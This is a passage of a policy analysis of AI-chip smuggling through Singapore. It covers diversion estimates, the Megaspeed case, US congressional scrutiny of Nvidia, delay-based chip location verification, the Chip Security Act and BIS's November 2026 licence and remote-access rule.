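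None of the six recommendations Grunewald and Fist made in 2025 is directed at Singapore's government. They want US companies to check buyers better and build location verification into chips, and BIS to have more money and more help from the intelligence agencies. Two of the proposals would also apply in partner countries. Owners would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved abroad, and foreigners could earn rewards for reporting violations, most of which Grunewald and Fist think occur in places "such as Malaysia, Singapore, and Taiwan". The 2025 list omits their 2023 proposal that Washington encourage Singapore and eight other governments to run their own end-user checks, with training from BIS and perhaps a trade deal as the incentive.

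Singapore is more prominent in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of them, Aperia for 10,000 and Li Ming for 5,600, together 45% of the total. But the Megaspeed entry represents about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without the Megaspeed entry, Singapore's share drops to 9%.

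Even a reliable total for chips smuggled into China would not measure Singapore's enforcement, because it would combine every route, and the shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The data also depend on which countries investigate. Aperia is on Epoch AI's list because Singapore charged its executives, whereas a country that never investigated anyone would appear to have no smuggling. Stricter policing in Singapore could also move the trade elsewhere without reducing it. Tom's Hardware described a Chinese AI company that had rented a Malaysian data centre through a Singapore subsidiary. As Singapore clamped down, the data-centre operator asked the company to register in Malaysia instead. That was remote access, not smuggling, but a smuggler could make the same switch.

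A fairer measure would be the share of controlled chips bought or handled by Singapore companies that are not at their documented locations, but nobody has published one. Random chip inspections, a method described in the 2023 CNAS paper, could supply part of it. If 1% of a large stock is missing, inspectors would need to check ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.01), or about 229, chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. This number depends on the share missing and barely on the size of the stock, so a few hundred checks would be enough for the chips declared to be in Singapore.

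### The Lee Kuan Yew School's case for verified trust

An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), part of the National University of Singapore, comes closer to assessing Singapore's own system. Published in May 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, it argues that Singapore should move from "assumed trust" to "verified trust". Singapore's trade system relies on most companies wanting to follow the rules. According to the article, this no longer holds for US chip controls because some traders see them as a hostile country's strategy and feel free to evade them, the profits are very large, and the perceived risk of getting caught has been low.

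The article says Singapore regulates goods fairly well as they enter and leave but has limited sight of them in warehouses, where someone can relabel or reroute them. It proposes tracing high-risk goods from end to end, using AI to spot odd patterns in shipments and inventories, raising penalties and the chance of detection, and designing the system with chip and logistics companies. It presents these changes as an upgrade and says the case is not a failure of Singapore's system.

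The diagnosis is plausible, and the warehouse point is more concrete than anything CNAS wrote about Singapore. But the article has no data on how often relabelling happens there, and it does not address the legal problem. Officials must decide which goods are high-risk before they can trace them, and Singapore's control list omits the chips that only the US restricts. Tracing those chips through every warehouse would bring Singapore close to enforcing US controls, which it has declined to do.

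## Congressional criticism, location verification and new US licence rules

Members of the US Congress first criticised Singapore, but by late 2026 they were mostly criticising Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The Trump administration nevertheless imposed new licence rules on chips bound for Singapore in November 2026. By then, Congress was considering a different remedy, which would use the chips' own hardware to check their location.

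### Whom the legislators blamed

In late January 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China committee, wrote to the White House about DeepSeek's chips. They proposed strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries cracked down on transshipment to China. In April 2025 the committee asked Nvidia about its sales in Southeast Asia.

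On 13 October 2025, four days after a New York Times article on Megaspeed, Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking that Commerce investigate the company, including any ties to US chip companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Commerce has since said that it opened an investigation in 2024. Cotton mentioned near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia but did not criticise either government. He gave them some credit, writing that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once their officials "began cracking down on chip smuggling this summer". This is weak evidence that Singapore's policing deters buyers. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so the orders would have stopped anyway.

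The letters of November 2026 were about American conduct, and the announcements of them do not mention Singapore. On 5 November Moolenaar and two other Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to brief them on his dealings with Alice Huang of Megaspeed and on Nvidia's protection against espionage, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). A week later they also wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary. The committee announced those letters in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), which called on Congress to pass four export control bills.

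On 19 November, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether his department had let Nvidia interfere with the Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had contacted investigators directly in August 2025, asked to meet one of them and said that Kessler had approved the contact. BIS replied that it does all its enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

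On 3 December, after years of denying that there was evidence of smuggling, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China. The admission makes his earlier denials untenable, but he gave no total that could help settle the dispute over the scale of smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

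Reports of the Senate hearing differ on when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, learned of concerns about Megaspeed. NPR reports that he learned of a US investigation of the company in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both could be true if he knew of the investigation but did not believe the suspicion. If NPR's date is right, Huang knew of the investigation months before Singapore's government, which says it first learned of US interest in June 2025.

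The senators directed their anger at Nvidia and the administration. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Southeast Asia featured mainly as a place where Chinese companies could get restricted chips through intermediaries or use them remotely. These problems, which Mollman (2026) describes in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, need different remedies.

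### How location verification works

Location verification is a remedy for the first problem, chips that physically move. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version that times a chip's reply to a server. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signed challenge containing a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and stops the clock. Since signals have a maximum speed, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

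Suppose the server is in Singapore and smugglers have taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is at most 5 × 200 / 2 = 500 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. Even over a link running at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a reply from Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds.

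A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds could still be in Malaysia rather than Singapore. Johor is just across the strait, and Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km away, is also within the limit. A signal can go from central Singapore to Johor Bahru and back in about a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary delays in routers and in the chip itself could easily hide a difference that small. The method can therefore show that a chip has stayed out of China, which is what Washington mainly wants to know, but it is much worse at checking whether a server declared to be in Singapore is really in Malaysia.

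A slow reply also doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the owner may have a bad connection or be sending the traffic by a roundabout route. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using delays as a first check and following up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection.

They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. This is very little next to Nvidia's revenue. The method also has an advantage over ordinary inspections. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. A replica has no secret key, so it could not answer the challenge. (Someone who extracted a real chip's key, or took control of one of the trusted servers, could still fake a reply.)

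Inspectors can learn little from this method about chips in transit or in storage, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. This gap is serious in the Megaspeed case. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials later raided a Megaspeed subsidiary, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found unused racks with the processors missing. To catch such cases, the rules would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply and treat a missed deadline as a warning.

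Location verification cannot detect remote access. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor over the internet, the chip is still where it should be, so it will pass every location test.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe random return requests, which would work on boxed chips. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register of chip owners and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, "such as Singapore, Thailand, and Malaysia". But the register would be hard to build because many chips change hands through small resellers outside the United States.

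### The Chip Security Act and the CSIS alternative

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). An August 2025 text on the House Rules Committee's website (2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

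The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 kept the one-year limit but gave Commerce more choice of verification method. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill, points out that delay-based checks are only one of about four options. Another is "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as a third. Attestations would be a weak choice, since Singapore's server prosecutions concern companies that allegedly gave suppliers false assurances. The Act's effect on smuggling would therefore depend heavily on which option Commerce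 picks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection now looks weak, because researchers had already built a basic prototype for the H100 and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own delay-based tool. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do such tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

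Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. This appears to be the tool that Nvidia announced as opt-in, so a smuggler would not switch it on. Voluntary software could still help if nearly all honest data centres used it, because a refusal would then stand out, but it can't replace a requirement.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three bills and needed only Scott's approval. The Chip Security Act is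 probably one of them, since Newsroom America named it in November as one of three under consideration. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text was still pending as of 4 December.

An older proposal would track shipments instead of chips. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a 2024 CSIS report by Harithas, recommended that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved logistics companies, named at the time of sale. Digital waybills would make shipping papers harder to forge. If a consignment did not arrive within a set time, the logistics company would have to tell BIS, which could then make a spot check. Most enforcement blacklists companies after they come under suspicion, whereas this system would let only approved companies handle the chips.

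The CSIS plan covers servers in transit, when location verification doesn't work. It would help less in a case like Aperia, where Singapore's prosecutors allege that the buyer took delivery of the servers and then sold them, because a logistics company would have recorded a successful delivery. Even with both systems in place, a server could disappear after delivery but before anyone switched it on, and inspectors would still have to look for it.

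Harithas also wanted regional units where BIS experts would work with officers seconded from national customs authorities. This arrangement would resemble the information sharing that Singapore and Washington began discussing in late 2026, though Singapore's limits on handing over evidence would still apply.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This is close to what Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for 22 months earlier.

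Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China had already needed a licence since November 2023, even for chips going to their offices in Singapore, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a seller could generally supply a Singaporean company without one, so a front company only had to convince the seller that it had no Chinese parent and no plans to divert the chips. BIS can now examine the buyer before the chips are shipped.

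The rule may also help Singapore's prosecutors. A company that wants chips will have to give more information about who will use them, and if it lies, the police may have a written record to use in a fraud case. But the rule won't stop someone from lying convincingly, and BIS may not have the staff to check every application well. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated.

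Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

BIS justifies the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. This is an assessment of the risk to the chips rather than of Singapore's policing, since a busy trading hub could have a high risk even with excellent enforcement. The rule comes closer to judging governments in its provision that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore has charged people and offered to help, which seems inconsistent with tolerating evasion. But it maintains that it has no duty to enforce US controls,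 and a hostile US official could hold that against it.

Another part of the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers remote access and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

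This control covers Chinese customers of a Johor data centre, whom location verification would miss. It depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers, so hidden ownership remains a problem. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That setup would be awkward for training one large model but could work well for running trained models.

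Lawyers and policy experts have criticised other aspects of the rule. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", which could matter if prosecutors ever accuse Megaspeed or its customers of breaking the old rules through remote access. BIS also took the unusual step of stating in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will have to run a licensing system that other agencies designed.

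Singapore's government responded on 16 November by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and restating its policy on companies that get round foreign laws. The next day Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore was studying the rule and would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026) in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*. She wanted people to judge relations with the United States as a whole rather than by one dispute.

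Some of Singapore's neighbours talked more about checking the chips. A Thai vice-minister promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres, and Malaysia had said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country. Singapore was running its own investigation, but its statement on the rule was mainly about reputation and access.

Access will depend on what BIS accepts as proof that a business is legitimate. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can make verification a condition of export, so a Singapore company might get its licence by agreeing to location checks or return requests. This arrangement would fit Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' controls. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.
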